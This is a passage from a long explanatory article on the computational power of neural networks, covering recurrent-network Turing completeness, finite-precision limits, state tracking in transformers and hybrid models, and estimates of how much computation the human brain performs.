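These theorems apply to inputs of a fixed size, but a person can read a text of any length and think about a problem for as long as it takes. Recurrent networks are a more natural match for that. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) proved in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* that recurrent networks can simulate any Turing machine, a property known as Turing completeness. In their networks, σ changes inputs below 0 to 0 and inputs above 1 to 1, and leaves the rest unchanged.

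The proof first replaces the machine's tape with two stacks. A stack is a pile of symbols where only the top one is accessible. One stack holds the tape to the left of the machine's reading head, and the other holds the rest. To move the head, the machine takes a symbol off one stack (a pop) and puts it on the other (a push).

The network stores each stack as a single number, q, in one unit. Each bit b becomes the base-4 digit 2b + 1, so 0 becomes 1 and 1 becomes 3. The stack 1, 0, with the 1 on top, is 3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125, and an empty stack is 0. The network then needs four operations:

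- **Read the top bit:** clip 4q − 2. Here 4 × 0.8125 − 2 = 1.25, which clips to 1.
- **Pop:** compute 4q − (2 × top + 1). Here 3.25 − 3 = 0.25, which represents a stack containing only 0.
- **Push b:** compute q/4 + (2b + 1)/4. Pushing 1 back gives 0.0625 + 0.75 = 0.8125.
- **Test for an empty stack:** clip 4q, which gives 0 if the stack is empty and 1 if it is not.

Each operation is a weighted sum plus a constant, clipped where necessary, which is what a unit computes. The digits 1 and 3 leave a gap between stacks with 0 on top, which are always below 0.5, and stacks with 1 on top, which are always at least 0.75. In plain binary, the numbers for the two cases could be arbitrarily close together, and no fixed multiplication followed by clipping could separate them all.

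The remaining units act as logic gates and keep track of which rule the machine should follow next. When a rule pops a stack, for example, one unit computes the popped stack and another computes the unchanged stack. The network adds a negative number to the input of the unit whose result isn't used, so clipping sets that unit's output to zero.

Siegelmann and Sontag found that 1,058 units are enough for a universal machine, which can run any program it receives as input. The network takes about four steps for each step of the machine it simulates. They allowed only fractions as weights, because a weight with infinitely many arbitrary digits could contain the answers to uncomputable problems. Chung and Siegelmann later reduced the number of units to 40 in *Turing Completeness of Bounded-Precision Recurrent Neural Networks*, although the small universal machine they used is much slower.

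If a Turing machine can simulate a brain, so can a recurrent network with 1,058 units, but the network would have to store almost everything about the brain in the digits of a few numbers.

### Where the proof needs unlimited precision

Each base-4 digit takes up two binary digits. A standard 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so a unit can store about twelve bits of a stack. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) puts the limit at roughly 15 zeros. Beyond the limit, rounding destroys the bottom of the stack, which is the far end of the tape. A 64-bit number has 53 significant binary digits and can store 26 bits. The precision must grow in proportion to the memory the program uses, so a program with a gigabyte of data would need stack values with about 16 billion binary digits in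 total.

The proof also lets the network run for any number of steps after it has read its input. In practice, a recurrent network usually takes one step per symbol and produces its answer right after the last one. Even if hardware allowed such long numbers, gradient descent would probably not find weights that use them this way, as both Weiss and colleagues and *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) point out.

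With fixed precision, however, a recurrent network whose state takes up B bits can be in at most 2^B different states (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026, *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?*). Without outside help, it can therefore recognise only regular languages, which are the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can identify. For example, the strings with an even number of 1s form a regular language, because two states are enough to track whether the count is even or odd. No such machine can identify the strings made of some number of opening brackets followed by equally many closing ones, because the number of opening brackets can exceed any fixed number of states.

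Researchers have described recurrent networks both as Turing complete and as equivalent to finite-state machines. Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026) argue in *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* that both descriptions are correct because they rest on different assumptions about arithmetic. Even the number format can matter. For example, one type of linear recurrence can determine whether a count is odd or even with unsigned integers, but not with floating-point numbers.

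### What recurrent networks can do with finite precision

Networks with finite precision can still differ greatly. Weiss and colleagues compared LSTMs with gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler design from 2014. An LSTM can count by setting its keep and add gates to 1 and adding 1 or −1 to a memory cell at each step. A GRU's new state is always an average of its old state and a value between −1 and 1, so it stays in that range and has to count in ever finer fractions.

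Researchers trained an LSTM and a GRU to recognise strings of n a's followed by n b's, with n up to 100. The LSTM made no errors up to n = 256. The GRU made mistakes within the range it had trained on, and above n = 38 it accepted strings with one b too many. On 1,000 random test strings, the LSTM scored 100% and the GRU 87%. The LSTM failed on longer strings too, because its gates were never exactly 0 or 1. It might add 0.99 to its count for each a and subtract only 0.98 for each b, and the difference builds up.

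Strictly speaking, the LSTM's counting also has a limit, although Weiss and colleagues call it unbounded. A counter stored as a 32-bit floating-point number stops at 2^24, or about 16.8 million, because adding 1 no longer changes it. Such a counter is still far more useful than a stack of twelve bits, even though both use the same 24 binary digits. What a finite network can do in practice therefore depends heavily on how it uses its digits.

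A network can also gain memory without more precision. Chung and Siegelmann designed a Turing-complete network of 54 units with fixed precision, plus two stacks of extra units that grow when the network needs more space. Each extra unit stores a few symbols, and the network works only on those near the top of the stacks. If the stacks cannot grow, the network can simulate only Turing machines with a limited tape, and it needs a number of units proportional to the tape's length. Backpropagation cannot train the growing stacks directly because they are not differentiable, and Chung and Siegelmann leave training to future work.

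Zubić and colleagues reach a similar result for networks that use tools. A tool with a fixed amount of memory does not expand what these networks can compute in principle, because a slightly larger network could do the same work internally. But a finite network that can read, write and move along an unlimited external tape is Turing complete, even with only a single layer of linear recurrence. They stress that their results do not cover whether networks can learn to do this.

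The limits of finite precision apply to every physical computer. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has about 137 billion bits, so it has a finite number of states and, strictly speaking, can recognise only regular languages. People call it a general-purpose computer because the number of states is enormous and they can add storage. A brain is also finite, and people add to its memory by writing things down. Schmidhuber's argument that networks can form NAND gates does not need unlimited precision, since each unit only has to output 0 or 1. A large enough recurrent network can do whatever a particular laptop can do, but it needs enough units to hold the laptop's memory.

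### Sutskever's ten-layer argument

The theorems apply to functions and programs in general. Ilya Sutskever, a computer scientist then at Google who later co-founded OpenAI, argued instead from the speed of the brain in *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning* (January 2015). He wrote that a human neuron fires no more than 100 times per second, so it can fire only about ten times in a tenth of a second. He concluded that a large network with ten layers "can do anything a human can in 0.1 seconds" if its connections have the right values. In an interview with Beyer (2015), *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, he made the narrower claim that 10 or 15 layers should basically solve perception problems such as vision, and said the argument dated back to at least the early 1980s.

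The firing rate gives only a rough estimate of the number of layers. The limit of 100 firings per second applies to a single neuron, but a signal passes through a chain of different neurons, each of which can fire as soon as its inputs arrive. If a signal took 5 milliseconds to pass from one neuron to the next, it could pass through 20 neurons in a tenth of a second. The number of layers may therefore be a few dozen rather than ten, which is still small.

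Sutskever also assumes that an artificial unit can do about as much as a real neuron. He acknowledged in the essay that this is "not scientific fact" and that real neurons could be much more powerful or much less. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever* (2020), he described his attitude at the time as "let's just assume it is and roll with it". A critic in *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to this assumption. If it took five layers of artificial units to reproduce what a neuron does each time it fires, ten firings would take 50 layers. Such a network would need more computation, but it could still exist, provided that what neurons do is computable.

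The word "anything" also needs a qualification, because a person who recognises a face in a tenth of a second draws on both long-term knowledge and what they were thinking or expecting a moment earlier. The network's weights can store the long-term knowledge, but the recent context has to be part of its input. Given only the image, the network could not reproduce responses that depend on that context.

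The most valuable part of Sutskever's argument is its limit on network size, which the universal approximation theorem does not provide. He reasons that the network does not have to be exponentially large, because the brain isn't. As an example of how much a few layers can do, he notes that a network with two hidden layers and a modest number of units can sort N numbers of N bits each. This result surprised him, so he trained a small network to sort ten 6-bit numbers and found it easy.

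The argument helped motivate Sutskever's very successful work with Alex Krizhevsky on convolutional networks for image recognition. By 2015, though, the best image-recognition networks had 20 to 25 layers, and they were getting deeper every year. Sutskever saw this trend as support for his view that depth matters, but it also suggests that ten layers were too few for the best results, at least with the training methods and network sizes of the time.

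Most of what makes human intelligence general takes much longer than a tenth of a second. At ten layers per tenth of a second, an hour of thought would require 360,000 layers. A recurrent network avoids this by reusing its weights. Sutskever said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that recurrent networks "can do anything we'd want a system to do". This is a reasonable extension of the ten-layer argument as a claim about what networks can represent, but the network's state must be large enough to hold everything a person remembers and learns during that hour (see "What a fixed-size memory can and cannot do").

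### The giant lookup table

A giant lookup table could represent human behaviour too. For example, a table could list every possible conversation up to a certain length, with a good reply next to each. A program that finds the current conversation in the table and prints the reply would pass any test of conversation within that length. It would even seem to learn, because the replies listed for later stages of a conversation would depend on what the other person had explained earlier. Such a table can represent any behaviour with a finite number of possible inputs. But the program only looks up replies, and whoever filled in the table must already have known them all.

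A lookup table can represent intelligent behaviour too, so this ability alone does not make neural networks a better route to general intelligence. The obvious difference is size. A table that answers a single yes-or-no question about black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels needs 2^100 rows, or about 10^30. Sutskever points out that a network with one hidden layer can work the same way, with one unit for each possible input. "Everything can be done given exponential resources," he writes, but he considers this irrelevant in a limited physical universe.

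No network of a realistic size can represent every such table. Sutskever notes that N weights of 32 bits each allow at most 2^(32N) different networks. There are 2^(2^100) ways to answer a yes-or-no question about all the 10-by-10 black-and-white images, so a type of network that could represent all of them would need at least 2^95 weights, or about 4 × 10^28. Any network that people can build can therefore represent only a tiny fraction of the possible functions, and universality theorems do not show that human thought falls within that fraction.

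The brain is better evidence, because it produces intelligent behaviour with far fewer than 10^30 parts. The functions behind human thought must therefore have a compact form, at least when built from neurons. They have a similarly compact form in a convolutional or recurrent network if a moderate number of artificial units can reproduce what one neuron computes.

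## What a fixed-size memory can and cannot do

A recurrent network has a fixed-size state, so it runs out of room when it has to reproduce many exact details of a long input. A transformer's store of keys and values grows with the input, but it has trouble tracking a long series of changes, at least if it must answer without first writing out intermediate steps.

### Following five cups

Suppose somebody puts five different cups in a row and repeatedly swaps any two of them. Working out the final order is an example of state tracking, which means keeping an up-to-date record of a situation through a long series of changes. Five cups have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders. Seven bits can represent 2^7 = 128 values, so they are enough to record the current order however many swaps there have been.

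A simple recurrent network can do the task with 1,200 units, one for each combination of the 120 orders and the ten possible swaps. A unit outputs 1 if the cups were in its order and the next input is its swap, and 0 otherwise. So exactly one unit is on after each step, and that unit determines the new order. Because every output is exactly 0 or 1, small errors don't build up as they did in the LSTM's counter, and the network can run indefinitely.

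A convolutional network of fixed depth fails because each output can depend on only a limited number of inputs. With filters three inputs wide and 50 layers, that limit is 101, so earlier swaps have no effect on the answer. A transformer's output can depend on every swap, so its difficulty must have a different cause.

### Why a transformer of fixed depth has trouble

The final arrangement of the cups depends on the order of the swaps. If the cups start as A, B, C, swapping positions 1 and 2 and then positions 2 and 3 gives B, C, A. Doing the same swaps in the opposite order gives C, A, B. Attention is good at finding a particular earlier input or averaging over many inputs, but knowing how often each swap occurred is not enough to determine the final arrangement.

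A transformer could instead combine neighbouring swaps in pairs. Two swaps in a row make one rearrangement, so 1,024 swaps become 512 rearrangements, then 256, and after ten rounds only one is left. But longer sequences need more rounds, and a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

There might be a cleverer method that works with a fixed number of layers. The main reason for doubting it comes from circuit complexity, which classifies problems by the circuits of logic gates that can solve them. Two classes matter here, and in both the number of gates may grow only as a power of the input length:

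- **NC1:** each gate has at most two inputs, but the depth of the circuit (the number of gates on its longest path) may grow with the logarithm of the input length, as in the pairing method.
- **TC0:** the depth is fixed, but a gate can have any number of inputs and can output whether most of them are 1.

With these majority gates, circuits in TC0 can add or multiply a list of integers and divide one integer by another, as *Compressed Subsequence Checking is PSPACE-complete* (2026) notes.

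*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains how two earlier results combine. First, anything a transformer of fixed depth can compute in a single pass is in TC0, if the number of digits in its arithmetic grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. Second, tracking swaps of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1, because a simple procedure translates every other NC1 problem into it. So if such a transformer could track five objects through any number of swaps, TC0 would contain all of NC1. The argument needs at least five objects, because with four or fewer the rearrangements break down into simple cycles that TC0 circuits can count.

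Complexity theorists expect TC0 and NC1 to differ, but nobody has proved it. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) calls proving strong limits on TC0 a central open problem, and notes that no such limits are known even for circuits three layers deep. In November 2026 Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about how hard polynomials are to compute. However, Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the proof provides no technique for separating traditional complexity classes, and TC0 and NC1 are such classes.

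Even if the two classes differ, the limit applies only when sequences can grow without bound. The pairing method handles 64,000 swaps in 16 rounds, so a transformer with several dozen layers might be able to represent a solution for sequences that long, though training might not find it.

### Why some recurrent networks share the limit

Not all linear recurrences escape this limit. In Mamba, one of the best-known designs, each number in the state follows a rule of the form

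h_t = a_t h_(t−1) + b_t

where a_t and b_t depend on the current input. Each number is multiplied by its own factor, so within a layer nothing can move from one place in the state to another. The final value is a sum of products, which a circuit in TC0 can calculate without going through the steps one by one. Mamba and its predecessor S4 therefore have the same limit as transformers, although they are recurrent.

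Gated DeltaNet, a linear recurrence from 2024, can mix the numbers in its state. At each step it computes a direction, k, and removes some of what the state contains in that direction before adding new content. Suppose the state is the pair (3, 7) and k points along the difference between the two numbers. Removing the difference completely gives (5, 5), which no longer shows which number was larger. Removing twice the difference swaps the numbers, giving (7, 3).

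An eigenvalue is the factor by which an update multiplies the state along a particular direction. In the example, the swap turns the difference from −4 into 4, so the eigenvalue is −1. The original Gated DeltaNet only allows factors between 0 and 1, so it can shrink a difference but cannot reverse it. Changing the formula to allow factors down to −1 lets a single layer follow the five cups. The updates remain linear, so training can still run in parallel. However, according to Merrill and colleagues, Qwen3-Next, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear all use the version without negative eigenvalues.

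Merrill and colleagues tested the difference by training small models to predict the value of one of five variables after a program had repeatedly swapped them. Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues was nearly perfect at every length they tried, while the transformer's accuracy fell quickly as the number of swaps grew. Without negative eigenvalues, Gated DeltaNet scored 21% after 64 swaps and 22% after 128, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

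### Why a fixed memory limits recall

Recall means retrieving an exact detail from earlier in the input. The simplest test of recall is copying, in which a network reads n random symbols from an alphabet of 32 and must then reproduce them. Each symbol carries five bits, so there are 2^(5n) possible sequences. A state of B bits has only 2^B possible values, so if 5n is greater than B, at least two sequences leave the network in the same state. It then produces the same copy for both, so at least one copy is wrong. No training method can remove this limit, and unlike the limit on transformers, it doesn't depend on an unproved assumption.

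The limit can be high, though. Merrill and colleagues built Olmo Hybrid, a language model with 7 billion weights and three recurrent layers, of a type called Gated DeltaNet, for every attention layer. Each recurrent layer has a state of 552,960 numbers. At 16 bits each, they take up 8.8 million bits, or about 1 mebibyte (MiB, roughly a million bytes), so the counting argument only rules out copying more than about 1.8 million symbols from the alphabet of 32. A full attention layer in a model of this size stores 512 MiB of keys and values for a text of about 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words). It uses as much memory as the recurrent layer's state after just 67 tokens. Many transformers share keys and values between parts of a layer, which brings 512 MiB down to 128 MiB in this example.

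Recurrent networks are bad at recall in practice, but not because their state has too few bits. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most 17 bits, so a text of 32,000 tokens needs about 70,000 bytes. The state of one recurrent layer could hold more than ten such texts if it stored them as efficiently as a computer file does.

Gated DeltaNet stores information less efficiently because it must support lookup. It adds pairs of keys and values together in a table of numbers, and retrieves a value by multiplying the table by that value's key. The result is exact only if the other keys are at right angles to that key. Otherwise, parts of other values get mixed in. Olmo Hybrid's keys are lists of 96 numbers, and at most 96 such lists can be at right angles to each other. Each of the 30 tables in a Gated DeltaNet layer can therefore hold only 96 unrelated pairs without interference.

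Trained networks may not use even that capacity well. When Merrill and colleagues tested small models on retrieving one bit from a list, Gated DeltaNet was right 83% of the time when the list had 64 bits and 68% when it had 128, where guessing would give 50%. The transformer was nearly perfect, and the hybrid made no errors.

### What mixed models can do that neither type can

A hybrid model can also solve problems that combine the two tasks. In one such problem, a program contains a long list of bits and five variables, each holding a position in the list. The program swaps the variables' values many times, and the model must then give the bit at the position that the variable *a* now holds. Merrill and colleagues call this problem state-based recall. They prove that a hybrid of attention and Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues can solve it for any number of bits and swaps, with numerical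 precision that grows only logarithmically with input length.

The hybrid can solve the task in two ways. Recurrent layers can follow the swaps to find which position *a* holds, and an attention layer can then look up the bit at that position. Or attention can look up all five bits first, and recurrent layers can then follow them through the swaps. A transformer alone cannot follow the swaps if TC0 and NC1 differ, and a recurrent network alone cannot hold the whole list once it is long enough. In the researchers' tests, the hybrid stayed almost perfect as the problems grew, while both pure designs got worse. A hybrid without negative eigenvalues fell to 57% accuracy with 128 swaps and 128 bits, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

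The researchers also proved, more generally, that hybrids can solve every problem in NC1 if they receive enough blank tokens after the input as working space. One such problem is working out whether a long formula made of ANDs and ORs is true. Attention layers translate the problem into a series of swaps of five objects, and recurrent layers carry out the swaps. Transformers with the same blank tokens can still only solve problems in TC0.

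Other theorems favour attention. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that three layers of full attention can solve a certain type of look-up chain, in which each answer determines the next question, while a hybrid with one full attention layer followed by 4,096 linear ones cannot. But the proof only covers hybrids that are extremely small relative to the input. In this example, the product of the number of attention heads, their width and their precision in bits can be no larger than the 1,024th root of the input length. Even if that product were only 2, the input would need at least 2^1024 tokens, so the theorem does not apply to any text that could exist.

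*Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (Eitan, Yehudai and Maron, 2026) proves a less extreme limit for questions that take several look-ups. To find the birthplace of somebody's father, for example, a model must first find out who the father is and then look up where he was born. To answer such questions, a standard hybrid block, with one full attention layer and several recurrent ones, must grow at least in proportion to the square root of the number of entries in the tables it searches. The limit disappears if the recurrent layers can also follow links through the keys and values that the attention layer has stored. In tests, a single block that could follow up to four links learned chains of up to four look-ups almost perfectly, while existing hybrids struggled with more than one. Real hybrids have many blocks, so even without this ability they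 can make some of these look-ups one after another.

These differences also appear in ordinary text, although they are small. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) compared Olmo Hybrid with Olmo 3, a transformer with nearly the same size, data and training. It measured the probability that each model assigned to the correct next token in books, news, code and other documents. In prose, the hybrid's probability was on average about 4% higher for content words such as nouns and verbs, and about 2% higher for function words such as "of". Its advantage almost vanished in long repeated passages, where the best prediction is a copy of the earlier text. In artificial tests, the hybrid was better at tracking which person had which attribute, and the transformer was better at predicting closing brackets.

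This roughly fits the theory, but predicting an ordinary noun rarely involves tracking hundreds of swaps. The hybrid's advantage on such words may have other causes, including its more efficient training (see "Whether performance keeps rising with computing power").

### StateBench

Swapping five objects is the hardest kind of state tracking with a fixed set of possibilities, and most everyday cases are easier. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduced StateBench, a test with four levels of difficulty based on how programs change their variables. The hardest level mixes swaps with ordinary assignments, and the easier levels replace the swaps with simpler operations. Solving each problem requires finding the variables' final values after 8 to 64,000 assignments.

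They trained models with 275 million weights from scratch on sequences of 8 to 256 assignments, and then tested them on longer ones:

| Kind of change | Example | Transformers | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A variable keeps its first value | let x = 4 | Learned the training lengths but failed on much longer sequences | Correct up to 64,000 assignments |
| A new value replaces the old one | x = 4, later x = 2 | Learned the training lengths but failed on much longer sequences | Correct up to 64,000 assignments |
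| The new value depends on the old one | x = x + 5 | Failed on longer sequences | Correct up to 64,000 assignments |
| Two variables swap values | x, y = y, x | Did not fully learn even the training lengths | Learned the training lengths but not unlimited ones |

The second and third kinds of change differ in how much of the past matters. If each new value replaces the old one, only the last assignment to each variable affects the answer. With x = x + 5, every addition since the last replacement counts, so missing even one makes the answer wrong. The researchers also analysed short Python programs from an existing test of code understanding. In many of them, changing a variable at almost any step would alter the output, so the harder kinds of tracking are relevant to real code.

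Hybrids performed much like Gated DeltaNet alone. On swaps, Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues handled sequences roughly ten times longer than those in training, but without them it began to fail as soon as sequences exceeded the training length. In theory, the version with negative eigenvalues can track swaps over any length, so its eventual failure comes from learning rather than a lack of expressive power. The same is true of transformers on the easier levels. Theoretical transformers can handle everything except swaps at any length, but trained ones failed on long sequences even when each variable kept its first value.

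Gated DeltaNet unexpectedly learned x = x + 5 without negative eigenvalues, although an earlier theorem seemed to rule out even telling odd counts from even ones without them. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, and the researchers found that rounding can help. In one of their examples, repeating an update would change nothing with exact arithmetic. But when the network rounds each product to two decimal places, the update turns the state (0.12, 0.15) into (0.11, 0.16), and applying it again turns the state back, so the state records whether the count is odd or even.

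Models trained on ordinary text did worse than models trained on the task itself. Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid answered about 90% of the problems correctly when new values replaced old ones, but did no better than guessing when values were swapped, at every length. Olmo Hybrid has the negative eigenvalues needed to track swaps, but it apparently didn't learn to use them for this from ordinary training text. Wording also mattered, as small models did much better when the problems were about "magic numbers" hidden in a text than when the same problems were about spreadsheet cells.

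The researchers also tested four commercial models released in September 2026: Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. All four did well on the two easier levels. On the two harder levels they got worse as the problems grew, and at lengths between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens they did no better than chance. On the hardest problems their scores were close to zero. The paper does not specify how much reasoning the models could write before answering or whether they could run code. Either could make a large difference, and the task would be easy for a model that could run the assignments as a program.

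### Writing steps down and looking things up

The limit on transformers applies to a single pass through the layers. A language model makes one pass for each token it writes, and that token becomes part of the input for the next pass. The model can therefore write down the order of the cups after every swap. To write each new order, it only has to look up the previous order and the next swap, which a few layers can do however many swaps there have been. The written text plays the role of a recurrent network's state, and the number of steps grows with the length of the answer.

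Writing out intermediate steps makes a large difference in theory. Ye and colleagues cite proofs that a transformer of constant size can carry out any polynomial-time algorithm (one whose number of steps grows no faster than a power of the input length) if it can write out its intermediate steps. They also cite a result, which doesn't depend on any unproved assumption, that a small transformer with a single layer can follow the chains of look-ups described above if it writes out its steps, while a small one with many layers fails if it doesn't write them out and the chain is long enough.

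However, following 64,000 swaps by writing out each step takes 64,000 lines, whereas a recurrent network only has to update seven bits as it reads. Mistakes also accumulate. If a model gets each line right with a probability of 99.99% and errors are independent, it has a 37% chance of completing 10,000 lines correctly and a 0.2% chance of completing 64,000. A token also carries only about 17 bits from one pass to the next, while a recurrent layer can pass on its whole state. A transformer can partly make up for this by looking back at the keys and values from earlier passes.

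Writing steps helps a recurrent network less, because the network must also fit what it has written into its fixed-size state. Ye and colleagues describe research showing that written steps make recurrent networks more powerful but still leave them exponentially less efficient on some algorithmic problems than transformers that write steps. Recurrent networks lack a way to look things up. If a recurrent network can store a million symbols in an external memory and read them back, its state needs only 20 bits to track its position while copying them. The same research found that adding retrieval or some attention can close the gap. With an unlimited external tape, a recurrent network is Turing complete, as the previous section explained.

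### People with and without pen and paper

People have similar limits. Most can repeat only about seven random digits (about 23 bits) after hearing them once. They can follow a few cups if the swaps are slow, but one lapse of attention can make them lose track. With pen and paper, they can copy thousands of digits and follow the cups for as long as their patience lasts. Writing gives people a place to record intermediate results and a store of details to consult later, both of which the artificial networks also need.

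No person could copy a million random symbols from memory after a single reading, so a recurrent network that fails to do this from its internal memory may still reach the human level. If the standard is nearly all the cognitive tasks that people can do, it would be unfair to test a network without notes, books and computers, which people normally have for the harder tasks. External memory is therefore acceptable for a claim about human-level intelligence, although the resulting system is more than a recurrent network with a fixed-size state.

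Notes cannot replace everything a person learns in an hour, so a recurrent network would need to keep much of it in its state. Language adds up to a modest amount of data. A person reading 250 words per minute reads about 15,000 words in an hour, or roughly 20,000 tokens, which is at most 340,000 bits. A single recurrent layer of Olmo Hybrid has 26 times as much room, although it cannot use all of that for exact recall. Sights and sounds contain far more data, but people remember few of them in detail. Developers can make the state larger, but a layer like Gated DeltaNet updates its whole state at every step, so a state a thousand times larger needs about a thousand times as much arithmetic per token.

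## How much computation would be enough

The third premise in the argument from the brain is that the amount of computation required is feasible. Nobody can directly measure how much computation the brain does, because neuroscientists don't know which of its physical details matter for thinking. The usual reference point is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020). Joseph Carlsmith, whose background is in philosophy, wrote it for the funder Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts.

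Carlsmith looked for a speed, in FLOP per second, that would be enough for every cognitive task the brain can do, given the right software. A lower speed might also be enough. He compares the problem to planning a bridge by counting the bricks in an old one. If the old bridge has 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but a better design might use far fewer.

### Counting signals between neurons

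The brain has about 10^11 neurons and between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the junctions through which one neuron's electrical pulses affect another. Carlsmith's summary of his report, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, assumes that a neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times per second on average, so 10^13 to 10^15 pulses reach synapses every second. Because a pulse is all or nothing, the simplest model only adds the synapse's strength to a running total when a pulse arrives, which takes one floating-point operation (FLOP). Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per pulse in case real synapses are more complicated, which gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second.

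This range also allows between 100 and a million FLOP per second to compute when each neuron fires. Carlsmith expects many neuroscientists to consider the high end of that allowance unnecessarily detailed. He thinks the overall range probably covers learning too, partly because much of it happens more slowly than firing. The brain has many other kinds of signal, including slow chemical ones, but he doubts they add much to the total.

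The requirement could still be higher. If a model had to update 10^15 synapses a thousand times per second, whether or not a pulse arrived, even one FLOP per update would come to 10^18 FLOP per second. The requirement could also be lower, because neurons are noisy and often duplicate one another's work. Counting parts can overestimate useful computation. A laptop's transistors, for example, switch far more often than the laptop does arithmetic.

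### Scaling up from the eye and the visual cortex

Another method scales up from a part of the nervous system that computers can already imitate. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that detecting edges and motion as the retina does takes 10^9 calculations per second. The brain is between 10^3 and 10^6 times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, which gives 10^12 to 10^15 for the whole brain. But the retina does more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating motion and adapting to different lighting. Deep networks that predict its output more accurately need perhaps 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP per second, which scales up to between 10^16 and 10^20 for the whole brain.

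Carlsmith also scaled up from EfficientNet-B2, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. It needs about 10^9 FLOP per image, and people recognise about ten images per second, so matching their pace takes 10^10 FLOP per second. In Carlsmith's middle case, also matching their accuracy takes 100 times more, or 10^12. He assumes that the task occupies 1% of the visual cortex, which has between 1% and 10% of the brain's neurons. The whole brain would then need 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second, and other assumptions give anything from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17. This agrees well with the count of synaptic events but only weakly confirms it, because Carlsmith describes two of the inputs as "very made-up".

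### Limits from energy and communication

Physics also suggests an upper limit on the brain's computation. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information uses at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, that is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits per second. An ideal computer using the same power could do at most 7 × 10^21 FLOP per second if each FLOP erased one bit, or about 10^19 if each erased as many bits as current multiplication circuits do.

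A computer can in theory do complicated calculations while erasing very few bits, so this is not a strict limit on the computation that the brain's abilities require. But several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were confident that the brain erases far more bits than the number of FLOP needed to match it.

The last method compares communication, which computer scientists measure in traversed edges per second, or how quickly a machine can follow links in a large random network. AI Impacts' *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* counts each pulse through a synapse as following one link and estimates that the brain follows 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 links per second. Sequoia, the record-holding supercomputer at the time, reached 2.3 × 10^13. Leading supercomputers could do 500 to 600 FLOP for each link they could follow, which would make the brain equivalent to between 10^16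 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second. In a different comparison by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, the brain communicated no better than a V100, a $10,000 chip that does about 10^14 FLOP per second. Both conversions assume that the brain has the same ratio of communication to arithmetic as a computer, which it may not.

Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, with less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. In 2020, the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could already do 4 × 10^17.

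### A convolutional network that imitates one neuron

These estimates depend heavily on how much computation a single neuron does. As *Dendrites and Efficiency* explains, Poirazi and Mel found in 2003 that imitating one pyramidal neuron, a common type in the cortex, took a two-layer artificial network. The first layer represented the dendrites, the branches that receive signals, and the second represented the cell body, where the neuron fires. Earlier studies of this kind only tried to match a neuron's average firing rate.

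In 2021, the neuroscientists David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London chose a harder target, a detailed simulation of a cortical neuron. They trained a temporal convolutional network, whose filters slide along time instead of across an image, to predict the simulated neuron's activity millisecond by millisecond. Their network had seven layers and 9.2 million weights, although four layers did nearly as well, according to *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*.

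Running 9.2 million weights per neuron a thousand times per second, with one multiplication and one addition per weight each time, takes 1.8 × 10^10 FLOP per second. For 10^11 neurons, the total is about 2 × 10^21 FLOP per second. Carlsmith says this study could suggest roughly that figure for the whole brain, which is two million times his central estimate.

But the calculation measures how much computation one particular imitation needs, and nobody has shown that an imitation needing less is impossible. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* describes a separately trained version with four layers and 31 million weights, which was larger mainly because it divided time into steps of 0.2 milliseconds instead of 1 millisecond. Running more than three times as many weights five times as often would raise the whole-brain figure about 17-fold, to 3 × 10^22, even though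 the brain would be no more complicated.

Most of that arithmetic would also be multiplication by zero. Nearly all of the 31 million weights are in the first layer, whose inputs are the pulses arriving at 2,200 synapses. Each synapse has about 14,000 of these weights, and they affect the output only when a pulse arrives there. At one pulse per synapse per second, a program that skipped the zeros would need about 31 million additions per second for the first layer and about 50 million FLOP per second for the rest. Simulating the whole brain would then take about 10^19 FLOP per second, several thousand times less than 3 × 10^22, with exactly the same outputs.

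Copying every neuron accurately may be unnecessary, just as a calculator program doesn't need to reproduce the voltages in a pocket calculator. But human neurons may be harder to copy than rodent neurons. In the models in *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, the dendrites of a human neuron can produce about 25 independent electrical spikes at once, compared with 14 in a rat neuron.

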